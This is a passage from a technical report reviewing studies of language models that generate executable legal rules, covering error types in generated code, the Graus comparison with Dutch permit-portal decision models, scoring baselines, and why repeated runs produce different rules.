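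"Valid syntax" here means that a parser, which checks code against the language's grammar, found no errors. The study didn't run the code, and a call to an invented function can be grammatical, so the score doesn't even rule out all loud errors. The gap between valid and correct code can be wide. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models on a language for describing how software systems should behave. Up to 26.6 per cent of attempts had valid syntax, but only 8.6 per cent were correct in meaning.

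The study's other four measures compare the generated code with the human version. ChrF counts shared sequences of characters, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts. Tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. CodeBLEU averages four comparisons: shared word sequences, shared word sequences with extra weight on Catala's keywords, shared pieces of structure, and matching links between variables.

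Giving GPT-4.1 sixteen examples instead of two raised its rate of valid syntax from 62.9 to 88.8 per cent. Its CodeBLEU score rose only from 48.4 to 52.2, a change within the margin of error. The extra examples seem to have taught the model more about Catala's grammar than about how to translate the law.

Lorenzo and colleagues print four outputs from their best model:

| Provision | Fault in the generated code | Case that exposes it | CodeBLEU |
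|---|---|---|---|
| A. Minimum wage of €11.27 an hour | none | none | 91.9 |
| B. Minimum wage of €8.70 in Mayotte | wrong start and end dates | a worker in Mayotte in June 2023 | 71.9 |
| C. Amounts for calculating housing benefit | wrong end date | a family claiming in March 2023 | 95.0 |
| D. Housing benefit for people who sublet | invalid syntax, missing exception, added date condition | a tenant who sublets a room to a 25-year-old | 28.6 |

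Sample A lost marks for a harmless difference. The human version applies the wage to dates before 1 May 2023, and the model's version applies it to dates up to and including 30 April 2023, which are the same dates.

The input for sample B was a single sentence giving the wage for Mayotte, with no dates. The model added the dates January to April 2023, while the human version covers May to December. The two versions therefore never set the wage at €8.70 on the same day. The generated rule still had a BERTScore of 95.1 per cent.

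In sample C, the model copied a long table of amounts correctly but added an end date that again wasn't in the input. The human version stops using these amounts after 31 December 2022, while the generated version uses them until the end of September 2023. For those nine months, families could get a benefit based on outdated figures. If the program also contained the 2023 amounts, Catala might instead stop with a conflict error.

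The wrong code in sample C scored higher than the correct code in sample A on CodeBLEU and ChrF, though slightly lower on BERTScore. This is a general weakness of comparing texts, because a wrong date barely changes the text of a long provision, while a correct rule in other words can look quite different from the original.

Sample D is the only one of the four whose faults a parser would catch. French law withholds housing benefit from tenants who sublet part of their home, except to a person under thirty or to certain elderly or disabled adults. The model left out the "except" clause and tried to fit everything into one condition. The code multiplies a yes/no answer by thirty years and adds the result to a date of birth. It also makes the rule depend on a date in April 2023 that is not in the article.

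The human version of sample D may also have a mistake. As printed, it appears to accept a subtenant older than thirty, but the article requires one under thirty. If so, a model that translated the article correctly would lose marks.

Unit tests, which run code on cases with known answers, could have shown how many of the 83 valid outputs decide cases correctly. Some exist for Catala, but they are scarce and cover whole programs instead of single provisions, so Lorenzo and colleagues left unit testing for later work. They suggest that the models' code often needs only moderate edits, but don't claim that it is usable without them.

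### Four statements in Wolfram Language

Running the code helps only if somebody reads the results carefully. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to turn four statements into executable rules in Wolfram Language, a programming language with a large store of built-in facts about the world. The paper came out in August 2026, but the model dates from January 2024. The study was very small, with one session and no repeats, and Wiles judged the output himself. It is useful mainly as a record of how errors got past a person who was checking for them.

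In a warm-up example about driving, GPT-4 called a nonexistent function, `ValidLicenseQ`, an error that was easy to catch. Wiles then accepted the translations of all four statements, one of them after three rounds. He didn't discover that three were wrong until he was preparing the paper.

The first statement requires people to leave the room if they are not wearing a tie or if they are blond. Under GPT-4's code, everyone has to leave. The code came with four tests, and the results looked good because in three of them the person did have to leave. The wrong result, which appeared first on the screen, was for Alice, who was wearing a tie and wasn't blond.

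Another statement requires a secretary to write down any action that the manager has a duty to perform. The code checks whether the action is on a list but not whether the person is a manager. Next to one test, GPT-4 had correctly written that Laura has no obligation because Dave is not a manager. But the program returned an obligation for Laura, and Wiles missed the contradiction.

One rule requires a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4's program for this rule looked the most impressive and used live orbital data to check a satellite, but the function GPT-4 chose measures distance along the Earth's surface and ignores altitude. The program would report a violation by a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station, because it calculates the distance between them as zero.

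The remaining statement, that every man must run, produced working code with a design flaw. The program labels every person it is given as a man instead of checking. If the legal definition of a man changed, a programmer would have to edit every rule that mentions men.

Wiles also wrote faulty tests of his own, for a different set of rules. They failed even though the rules were correct. Such false alarms waste time, but they prompt someone to look at the code.

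### Which errors newer models make less often

Nobody seems to have tracked the same types of legal translation error across several generations of models, so the evidence on particular errors comes from studies with other aims. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, still describes translating provisions into symbolic rules as error-prone despite better models.

Kant and colleagues offer the most direct comparison. They gave each model a list of the facts in a claim and of the existing rules it could call, then tested its programs on known cases. On the fertility coverage, programs by OpenAI's o1 averaged 95 per cent correct, against 56 per cent for the older GPT-4o. On a longer coverage for infertility, o1 scored 87 per cent and GPT-4o 37 per cent. In their printed example, o1 included both age conditions and GPT-4o missed one. But o3-mini, a cheaper model released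 after o1, scored only 58 per cent on the first coverage and 72 per cent on the second, and made both loud and silent errors.

The problem of language models confusing permissions with duties may be largely solved. In Horner and colleagues' final results, every term had the right label, but even the best method fully matched only 36 of the experts' 52 rules. The earlier confusion disappeared after they improved the prompt, so newer models may not be the reason.

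Nested exceptions also seem to be getting easier. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly decided 7 of 68 cases under an invented spacecraft law, and it got all seven wrong again on each of ten repeats. In April, under the same model name, it got only one of the 68 wrong. The models were deciding cases directly, so this is only indirect evidence of how well they write rules. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that makes a competing rules engine.

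Recent models still make many mistakes when they have nothing to test their code against. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5, write programs that check building designs against ten requirements from Singapore. Experts had restated each requirement as unambiguous logic in plain language, so the models had to work out the geometry but not interpret the regulations. With only the experts' text, the programs averaged 47 per cent accuracy. The average rose to 85 per cent when the models worked in a fixed cycle of planning, writing and testing, with a sample building on which experts had marked the correct results. Every model gained at least 24 percentage points. Tests on the marked building revealed some errors that didn't stop the programs from running, and the models could then correct these much as they correct syntax errors.

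## Comparing generated rules with official ones

Generated rules can be compared with those in the Dutch permit portal, which already decide real cases. Graus took 95 of the portal's decision models, had a language model write its own version of each from the legal text, and compared the two. Fifty of the official models determine what the law requires for an activity: nothing, compliance with general rules, a notification or a permit. The turbine rule from the opening section is one of these. The other 45 check whether a notification or permit application is complete. Graus calls the two types outcome models and requirements models. This report calls them *duty models* and *submission models* to avoid confusion with outcome equivalence, which applies to both.

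Most of the official models are bigger than the turbine rule. They average about ten inputs and 66 table rows, though sizes vary widely. The logic is fairly shallow because about 90 per cent of the rows test a single condition.

### The prompts

For each official model, Graus collected the legal articles it links to and any articles in the same act that those articles refer to. He gave these articles to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The prompt also explained how DMN works and included one official model of the same type, with its legal text, as an example.

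He compared four versions of this prompt: one with nothing added, one with *semantic role labels*, one with the official model's interface, and one with both. Semantic role labels mark who does what to whom. For an article on discharging cooling water, they marked "cooling water" as an object, "discharged" as an action and the municipal executive as a recipient. A smaller language model trained on Dutch statutes produced the labels.

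Graus ran each of the four versions five times for each of the 95 official models, using a different example each time. This produced 1,900 generated models. GPT-5.1 could not run its rules on test cases and correct them.

### Measuring layout

To measure structural similarity, Graus treated each decision model as a network of nodes connected by arrows and used a method called the *shortest-path kernel*. It works like this:

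1. Replace the name of every node with its type: input, decision or output.
2. For every pair of nodes that the arrows connect, find the shortest path and count its steps.
3. Describe each pair by its starting type, its end type and the number of steps, and count how often each description occurs.
4. Compare the counts for the two models.

*Graph Kernels* (2019), a survey of such methods, gives the same kind of three-part description. For the last step, *Matching Models for Graph Retrieval* (2021) has a formula that puts every score between 0 and 1, the range in which Graus's scores lie. If a description t occurs aₜ times in model A and bₜ times in model B, then:

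similarity(A, B) = Σ aₜbₜ / (√Σ aₜ² × √Σ bₜ²)

The official turbine rule passes each of its four answers through a separate decision node before they meet in the final table. Following the arrows, it has four one-step paths from an input to a decision, four one-step paths from a decision to the output, and four two-step paths from an input to the output. Suppose a generated version sends all four answers to a single decision node, which then feeds the output. Its counts are 4, 1 and 4, so:

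(4×4 + 4×1 + 4×4) / (√48 × √33) = 36 / 39.8 ≈ 0.90

Another version might connect the four inputs directly to the output. It would score 0 because it would have only one-step paths from input to output, and the official model has none. Yet all three versions can contain exactly the same rule. A version with the official layout scores 1 whatever its tables contain.

Graus also considered two alternatives. Counting the edits needed to turn one network into the other took too much computation for some of the models. Comparing small patterns of three to five nodes gave scores above 0.95 whatever the prompt, so it didn't distinguish between the prompts.

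### Measuring results

Graus calculated outcome equivalence separately for each generated model:

outcome equivalence = cases where both models give the same result / all test cases

The official and generated models must take the same inputs, so he could compare them only for the prompts that included the interface. Among the duty models, he chose those with at most ten inputs, all yes/no questions, and tried every combination of answers. That left 24 of the 50 duty models, with 2,712 cases. For submission models, he also allowed text inputs with a few fixed answers, such as "Over 600 m3" and "Not over 600 m3", which left 34 of the 45, with 10,368 cases. Altogether he tested 58 models on 13,080 cases.

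The averages weight every model equally, so a model with four yes/no inputs and 16 cases counts as much as one with ten inputs and 1,024 cases. They leave out the largest duty models because those had too many inputs to test. These models are probably the hardest to generate, so the average for all 95 might well be lower.

GPT-5.1 also worded its results in different ways, so Graus used keywords to sort the duty models' answers into four categories. Any answer sorted into the wrong category would distort the score.

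### What the interface added

| Given to GPT-5.1 | Similarity, duty models | Similarity, submission models | Same result, duty models | Same result, submission models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0.315 | 0.356 | - | - |
| Text and role labels | 0.320 | 0.430 | - | - |
| Text and interface | 0.433 | 0.549 | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| Text, labels and interface | 0.432 | 0.551 | 42.6% | 60.4% |

Supplying the interface raised structural similarity by 37 per cent for duty models and 54 per cent for submission models. Role labels raised it only for submission models, and only when GPT-5.1 didn't have the interface. With the interface, the labels raised agreement on results by 2.4 percentage points for duty models and 1.2 for submission models.

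When GPT-5.1 worked from the text alone, without the interface, it tended to include too many inputs. Its duty models had 14.3 inputs on average, compared with 9.5 in the official ones, and its submission models had 17.3, compared with 10.3. On the portal, these extra inputs would mean a longer questionnaire for the applicant.

Graus concludes that experts should define the interface, let a language model write the logic and then check that logic. The evidence for the first step is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the measured gain is only in layout. Some of that gain is automatic, since a prompt that lists the official inputs makes it easy to get the number of input nodes right. It is unknown whether the interface also makes the rules decide more cases correctly, because rules with different inputs can't run on the same cases, so Graus has no outcome scores for the prompts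 without the interface. A fixed interface is still useful because it lets an agency test several versions of the rules on the same cases.

An interface also contains some of the legal analysis. The turbine rule's four questions cover every relevant fact, including the wind-farm condition that a model might otherwise miss, so the model only has to work out which answers lead to the duty.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes a case where a single input revealed part of the answer. The rules determine which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. A 2015 reform introduced new limits, and a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old ones keep their status until March 2018. One prompt contained only the current law and omitted that provision, but the interface included a field for whether the company had qualified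 before 2015. The language model used this field to give such companies a three-year grace period under a different article. Until 2018, the results were the same as under the missing provision.

Graus argues that an expert would have to identify the relevant facts and possible results anyway. That seems right, but he took each interface from a finished official model. Someone starting on a new law might leave out an input, and the study doesn't show what GPT-5.1 would do then.

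### How often the results matched

On average, the generated models gave the official result in 51.3 per cent of cases when the prompt included only the interface, and in 53.1 per cent when it also included role labels. Scores varied a lot between runs. In the best of the five runs with role labels, 19 of the 58 models matched the official one on every case and 29 matched on at least 90 per cent, but an agency could identify the best run only if it already had the right answers.

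Structural similarity was a poor guide to how often a generated model agreed with the official one. Among generated models with a similarity of at least 0.5, 36 per cent agreed with the official model on fewer than half the cases. Among those that agreed on at least half, 39 per cent had a similarity of 0.5 or less. Graus doesn't report what share of structurally dissimilar models agreed on fewer than half the cases, so it is hard to say whether a similar structure makes agreement more likely.

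A generated model can be similar to the official one and still give different answers. One submission model checks whether a notification about a wind turbine's noise is complete (a separate rule decides whether the owner has to notify at all). GPT-5.1's version had a similarity of 0.85 to the official model, with eight decision nodes instead of eleven, but the two agreed on only 30 per cent of cases. The answer is either yes or no, so if the generated model never returned anything else, reversing every answer would have raised agreement to 70 per cent. This suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps a reversed condition, though Graus doesn't trace the cause.

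The other official model checks permit applications for alarm systems. GPT-5.1 used two decision nodes instead of nine, which gave a similarity of 0.37, but its version matched the official result on every test case. It left two of the four inputs unconnected. The official model only checks that those two questions have been answered, whether with "yes" or "no", so Graus considers this a valid simplification.

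That is true of the cases he tested, but none of them left a yes/no question blank. If the portal can pass on an application with such a question unanswered, the official model would treat the application as incomplete, while the generated one could accept it. This is a significant gap because the model's purpose is to find missing information.

### Pass-through nodes and placeholders

In the official duty models, 54.7 per cent of nodes pass on their input unchanged, as do 45 per cent of nodes in the submission models. An answer typically goes through a chain of three or four nodes, one of which checks that the applicant has answered, while the others don't alter the value. GPT-5.1 left out 83 to 100 per cent of these pass-through nodes and usually put the check for a missing answer directly into its decision tables.

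This explains much of the difference in size and also lowers structural similarity for a reason unrelated to the law. With the interface in the prompt, GPT-5.1's duty models averaged 5.9 nodes besides the inputs, compared with 23.0 in the official ones. In the turbine example, removing the four pass-through nodes reduced the similarity score to 0.

Graus regards the chains as a modelling convention, but adds that whether to drop them depends on what else they are for. They may well have a use in the portal. Some pass-through nodes have "herbruikbare set" (reusable set) in their names, and IPLO's *Wegwijzer informatie toepasbare regels*, a Dutch government guide for people who write the portal's rules, recommends reusable questions so that applicants don't have to answer the same question twice. The portal can also combine rules from a municipality, a water board, a province and the national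 government into one questionnaire, as IPLO's *Het lagenmodel van de STTR uitgelegd* explains. A compact generated model could give the right results on its own but be awkward to combine with other rules.

The placeholders affect the outcome scores more directly. Of the 24 duty models that Graus tested, 17 have an input called "vaste waarde FALSE" ("fixed value FALSE"). According to IPLO, authors use fixed values to include a legal rule without showing it to the applicant. Graus found that the models with this input produce a constant result instead of applying real decision logic. GPT-5.1 could not work out the purpose of such an input from the text of a statute.

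Without the 17 placeholder models, average agreement on duty models rises from 42.6 to 57.3 per cent, so those 17 must have averaged about 36.5 per cent. Graus doesn't mention holding the placeholder at FALSE. If he tested it as both TRUE and FALSE, as he did with ordinary yes/no inputs, half the test cases for these models could never occur on the portal. The 57.3 per cent is probably a fairer measure of how well GPT-5.1 translated the law, but it comes from only seven models.

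### Long sentences and the choice of example

Graus also compared scores for different kinds of legal text. Structural similarity was lowest where the sentences were long:

| Average sentence length | Similarity, duty models | Similarity, submission models |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14 words | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 14–17 words | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 17–24 words | 0.22 | 0.39 |

References to other laws mattered only for duty models, whose similarity fell from 0.60 for texts with up to four references to 0.37 for those with nine or more. One likely reason is that the prompts included referenced articles only if they belonged to the same act, so GPT-5.1 lacked definitions found in other laws. Duty models also scored lower when the explanatory notes were long.

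Shorter sentences would not necessarily fix the problem. Long sentences often express complicated rules, which probably have larger official models with more pass-through nodes. That would lower similarity even if GPT-5.1 understood the text perfectly. Graus doesn't separate these effects or report how sentence length relates to outcome equivalence.

The example in the prompt also made a difference. Graus ranked the examples and GPT-5.1's results by how closely they resembled the official model that GPT-5.1 was supposed to reproduce. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was only 0.12 with the text alone but 0.36 when the prompt included the interface. He suggests that a fixed interface helps the language model make better use of the example for the parts it still has to design.

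With the text alone, the five runs for a target also tended to differ more in structural similarity when its five examples resembled each other more (a correlation of 0.50). One would expect the reverse, and Graus tentatively suggests that similar examples may reinforce patterns unlike the target. With the interface, the correlation fell to 0.14, which could be due to chance.

An agency can't directly apply the finding about close examples to a new law, because the law has no official model to compare the examples with. The agency would have to guess from the law's subject or wording which existing model is closest.

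### What a score is worth

A score of 53 or 94 per cent means little unless we know how a trivial program would score. The table below compares five versions of the turbine notification rule, under which only one of the sixteen combinations of answers leads to the duty. The last column is the average of the percentage score on that combination and the percentage score on the other fifteen.

| Version of the rule | Cases decided wrongly | Outcome equivalence | Average of the two groups |
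|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Wind-farm exclusion missing | 1 | 94% | 97% |
| Wind-farm and North Sea exclusions missing | 3 | 81% | 90% |
| Wind-farm exclusion reversed | 2 | 88% | 47% |
| Always "general rules only" | 1 | 94% | 50% |

The program that never finds a duty scores higher on outcome equivalence than the rule with two missing exclusions, although that rule does require the owner of an ordinary land turbine to notify. For a rule with ten yes/no conditions that must all hold, a program that always answers "no" would be right for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations, or 99.9 per cent. Averaging the scores for cases with and without a duty exposes the problem, because the constant program gets every duty case wrong.

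Graus doesn't report what always giving the same answer would have scored on the 58 models. The submission models return yes or no, so always giving the more common answer for each model would score at least 50 per cent. GPT-5.1 averaged 59 to 60 per cent on these models, only about ten points above that minimum. For duty models with two possible results, such as the turbine rule, the minimum is also 50 per cent, but it is lower for those with more. GPT-5.1 averaged 40 to 43 per cent across all duty models. Graus has published the official models and his code, so someone could calculate the exact baseline.

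Graus counts unusual combinations of facts as much as common ones. He calls this scoring conservative, but it could also make a bad program look good. The sixteen turbine cases include a structure in the North Sea that generates no electricity and has a rotor under 2 metres, which hardly anyone would ask about. Most people who use the portal for this rule probably want to build an ordinary turbine on land. Only one of the sixteen combinations leads to the duty, so a program that always answered "general rules only" would get 94% of the cases right. If 70 out of 100 users fell under that one combination, the same program would be right for only 30 of the 100.

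Outcome equivalence also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. Telling someone to apply for a permit they don't need counts the same as telling someone who needs a permit to go ahead without one.

### Newer models

The study's biggest limitation is probably that it tested one model in one set-up. Switching off reasoning may have made GPT-5.1 perform much worse. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases, the models that answered without reasoning did far worse than the best ones. GPT-5.1 also had no test cases to work with, and Anand and colleagues found that these greatly improved programs for checking building designs. Nobody seems to have repeated Graus's experiment with a newer model, but two other studies partly overlap with it.

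Bae had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models write the Korean company rules as Python functions with a fixed interface. He compared the functions with a version he had written by hand and with 10,901 statements that 1,677 listed companies had made about their own status in annual reports. The table gives the results for Gemini.

| Given to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Agreement with Bae's version | Agreement with companies' statements |
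|---|---|---|
| Interface and the exact provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Interface but no law | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Companies declared themselves small or medium-sized in 66 per cent of the statements in this study, so a program that always gave that answer would score 66 per cent. Gemini's rules scored about 23 points above this baseline with the legal text, and more than 20 points above it with the interface but no legal text, presumably because Gemini's training data covered the rules or they could be inferred from the interface. Graus didn't test GPT-5.1 with an interface and no legal text, so it's unclear how much the legal text contributed to its scores.

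Gemini's 98.9 per cent isn't comparable with GPT-5.1's 53 per cent, because Bae tested one set of rules instead of 58 and used real companies as cases, most of them far from the limits where the rules are hard to apply. The functions from GPT-OSS 120B, a recent open model, differed greatly from both Bae's version and the companies' statements.

The other study supports Graus's finding about layout. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, formalize ten provisions of EU law. They had no official versions to compare with, so they compared the models' versions with each other. For each pair, they measured how much of the two structures matched and counted the *edge cases*, the minimal combinations of facts on which the two versions give different results. There was almost no correlation (0.09) between structural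 match and the number of edge cases. Even among the quarter of pairs that matched most closely in structure, only 42 per cent were logically equivalent.

Their method matches legal concepts by meaning, whereas Graus compared only the shape of the network. This difference makes the studies' agreement more convincing, because it suggests that the weak link between structure and results isn't just a side effect of the Dutch pass-through nodes or the shortest-path measure. It is still unclear how often a newer model would match the official Dutch rules.

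## Why repeated runs give different rules

Two runs can produce different rules even when the legal text and the prompt are identical. Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, which users can often reduce, and some comes from rounding errors on the provider's computers, which most users can't control. The provider may also change the model without notice. In other cases, the rules may differ because the prompt changed between runs.

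### Random choice and temperature

A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, at the rotor condition of the turbine rule, a model gives the sign > ("more than") a probability of 80 per cent and ≥ ("at least") 20 per cent. One run in five then gets the threshold wrong. Everything the model writes afterwards also depends on the token drawn, so a different choice early on can lead to a very different program.

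A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token.

| Temperature | Chance of ≥ if it starts at 20% | Chance of ≥ if it starts at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 40% |
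| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A low temperature makes repeated runs more consistent when one token is much more probable than the rest, but it barely helps when two tokens are almost equally probable. Graus used a temperature of 0.1 for the Dutch rules.

Some models don't let users change the temperature. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports that OpenAI fixed it at 1 for o1, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't change it for GPT-5.

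### Rounding errors that depend on other users

Repeated runs at a temperature of zero often give different text, although in theory they should give the same text every time. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

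A language model does a very large number of such sums for each token. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions can change with the size of the batch. The load on the server can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason commercial services give varying output at temperature zero. The company sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In total there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

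When the company replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text the usual way, checking it with fixed calculations, and redoing any part that differs.

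An agency that runs an open model on its own machines can use these methods. With a commercial model, it can use them only if the provider supports them. Identical output may also require the same hardware and software, since *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists different processors, drivers and software libraries as further causes of variation.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. In reasoning models, the top two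 candidates for the next token are often nearly tied, so a small numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and a change near the start can affect thousands of later tokens.

### Prompt wording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's legal answer even if the meaning stays the same. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* by putting 138 short insurance disputes, each worded nine ways, to 15 models. In one dispute, a policy covers "car accessories", and the question is whether that includes a damaged GPS navigator. Some wordings ended in "yes or no?", others ended in "no or yes?", and some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

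Only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same judgement under all nine wordings of the question. When the statement in the question changed from "is covered" to "is not covered", the share of disputes in which one version of Meta's Llama-70B found the person covered moved by 46 percentage points. The researchers warn that a party to a dispute could keep rewording the question until the model gave the desired answer.

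The result exaggerates the problem for current models. One of the nine wordings asks whether the model disagrees that somebody is *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. Most of the models were small, and the researchers took the judgement from the first token, so the models could not reason before answering. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15 models, gave the same judgement under at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 disputes.

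The worked example in a prompt for writing rules can have a similar effect. Graus used a different example for each of his five runs, so the differences between the runs combine the effect of the example with random variation.

### Changes behind the same model name

A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 did better on Simpson and colleagues' spacecraft cases in April than in March. The main experiment in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sent its requests to "jev-latest", a name that points to the newest version of a grading model, and didn't record which version answered. A follow-up test on the same day did record it, and all 2,250 answers came from version 1.13.0.

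Asking for a dated version of a model is safer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did this, but say they still can't guarantee that anyone could reproduce their results, because the companies develop the models privately.

A model update does not affect rules that an agency has already saved. But if the law changes and the agency generates the rules again with the new model, any difference from the old rules could come from the amendment or from the model. Running the new model on the old text as well would help identify the cause.

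### Repeated answers to legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how often a model gives different answers to the same question. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, so each case had a serious argument on both sides. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party, with the names changed. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should win, with the temperature set to zero.

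| Model | Questions with contradictory answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

o1 was also tested on 50 of the questions and contradicted itself on 14. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent of the three models in the table, but was no better than GPT-4o at predicting the court's decision.

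Both this study and the one on insurance disputes test answers, so they don't measure how often a model would write different rules from the same statute. It is hard to guess whether rules would vary more or less than answers. They might vary less, since the appeals cases were chosen because judges disagreed about them, while agencies mostly want to code provisions that are fairly clear. But writing a rule set involves many choices, which could make rules vary more. If there are 30 independent choices, and each comes out the usual way in 98 per cent of runs, all 30 do so in only 55 per cent of runs.

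### Repeated runs of code and logic

No study seems to have given a model the same statute and prompt many times and measured how differently the resulting rules decide cases. Horner and colleagues saw that their Australian rules varied even after fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random draws, but they didn't measure how much. The closest evidence comes from ordinary programming and from translating single sentences into logic.

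In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming tasks, drawn from three collections, five times. They ran the five programs for each task on the same tests. The table gives the share of tasks for which all five programs agreed on none of the tests.

| Collection | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
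|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 47.6% | 18.3% |

At temperature 1, for 40 per cent of the HumanEval tasks, one of the five programs generated for the task passed every test and another passed none. Lowering the temperature made the programs more alike but no more correct. On CodeContests, they passed about 15 per cent of tests at either temperature. Longer task descriptions tended to produce less similar programs, so rules generated from long statutes may also vary more between runs. Asking for concise code made the programs more alike.

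GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones probably vary less between runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. About 96 per cent of its test cases were valid in each run, although the individual cases could differ.

*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of repeated formalization. A model translates the same passage into logic ten times, and a solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent. The passages are not statutes, but the same approach would work for a legal provision.

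### Text, layout and results

Two runs can produce rules that differ in their text, their layout or the results they give. These differences need separate measures, because only different results affect the people the rules apply to.

Ouyang and colleagues measure *textual stability* by finding the longest series of words that appears in the same order in two programs, with or without other words in between, and dividing its length by the number of words in the first program. They measure *structural stability* by comparing the programs' syntax trees. For decision models, one could instead apply Graus's shortest-path measure to each pair of runs. Ouyang and colleagues measure *behavioural stability* by running all the programs on the same tests and calculating the share of tests on which every program gives the same output.

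Suppose the first run encodes the turbine rule as "E and R and not F and not S". The table compares this version with those from two other runs.

| Other run | Text | Layout | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and R and not S and not F | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| E and R and F and not S | 89% | 100% | 88% |

The first alternative only swaps the order of the two exclusions, so it is the same rule. The second omits a "not" and gives the wrong result for two of the sixteen combinations, yet its text is closer to the original. Comparing results this way requires every run to use the same interface.

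When a solver can sort the runs into groups of equivalent rules, Hou and colleagues summarize the groups by their *entropy*:

entropy = −Σ P log P

Here P is the share of runs in each group. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all ten runs fall into one group, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly between two groups.

A few runs can easily miss a rare error. If one run in ten leaves out the wind-farm exclusion, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that five runs all include it. An agency would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

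### The best of five runs

In the better of Graus's two set-ups, 19 of the 58 models, or about a third, matched the official results completely in at least one of five runs. This doesn't tell us how often a single run succeeds. If every rule had the same chance p of being right on each run, and the runs were independent, then:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 1/3, so p = 1 − (2/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.08

An agency that generated each rule once would get about 8 per cent of them right. If the language model instead always got the same third of the rules right and the rest wrong, the best-of-five figure would still be one third, but a single run would get 33 per cent right.

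Counting how many of the five runs succeeded for each rule would easily distinguish these situations. In the first, only about three of the 58 rules would be right more than once. In the second, 19 would be right all five times. Graus doesn't give these counts, but he describes the successes as inconsistent, so the second situation can't fully explain the results.

Hou and colleagues' figures for small open models look much more like the second situation. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B translated 42.7 per cent of passages correctly on the first attempt, and the figure was the same when a passage counted as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 15.6 to 21.9 per cent. If every passage had the same 15.6 per cent chance on each attempt, ten attempts would have raised the figure to about 82 per cent. When these models got a passage wrong, they usually got it wrong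 on all ten attempts.

Picking the best of five runs also takes a reference model, which an agency coding a new law doesn't have.

### Majority voting

Without a reference, an agency could generate several versions and keep the one that comes up most often. With five independent runs, the chance that at least three are right is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This is the chance that voting picks the right version if all the wrong versions are the same. If the wrong versions all differ, two correct runs are enough for the right version to win the vote.

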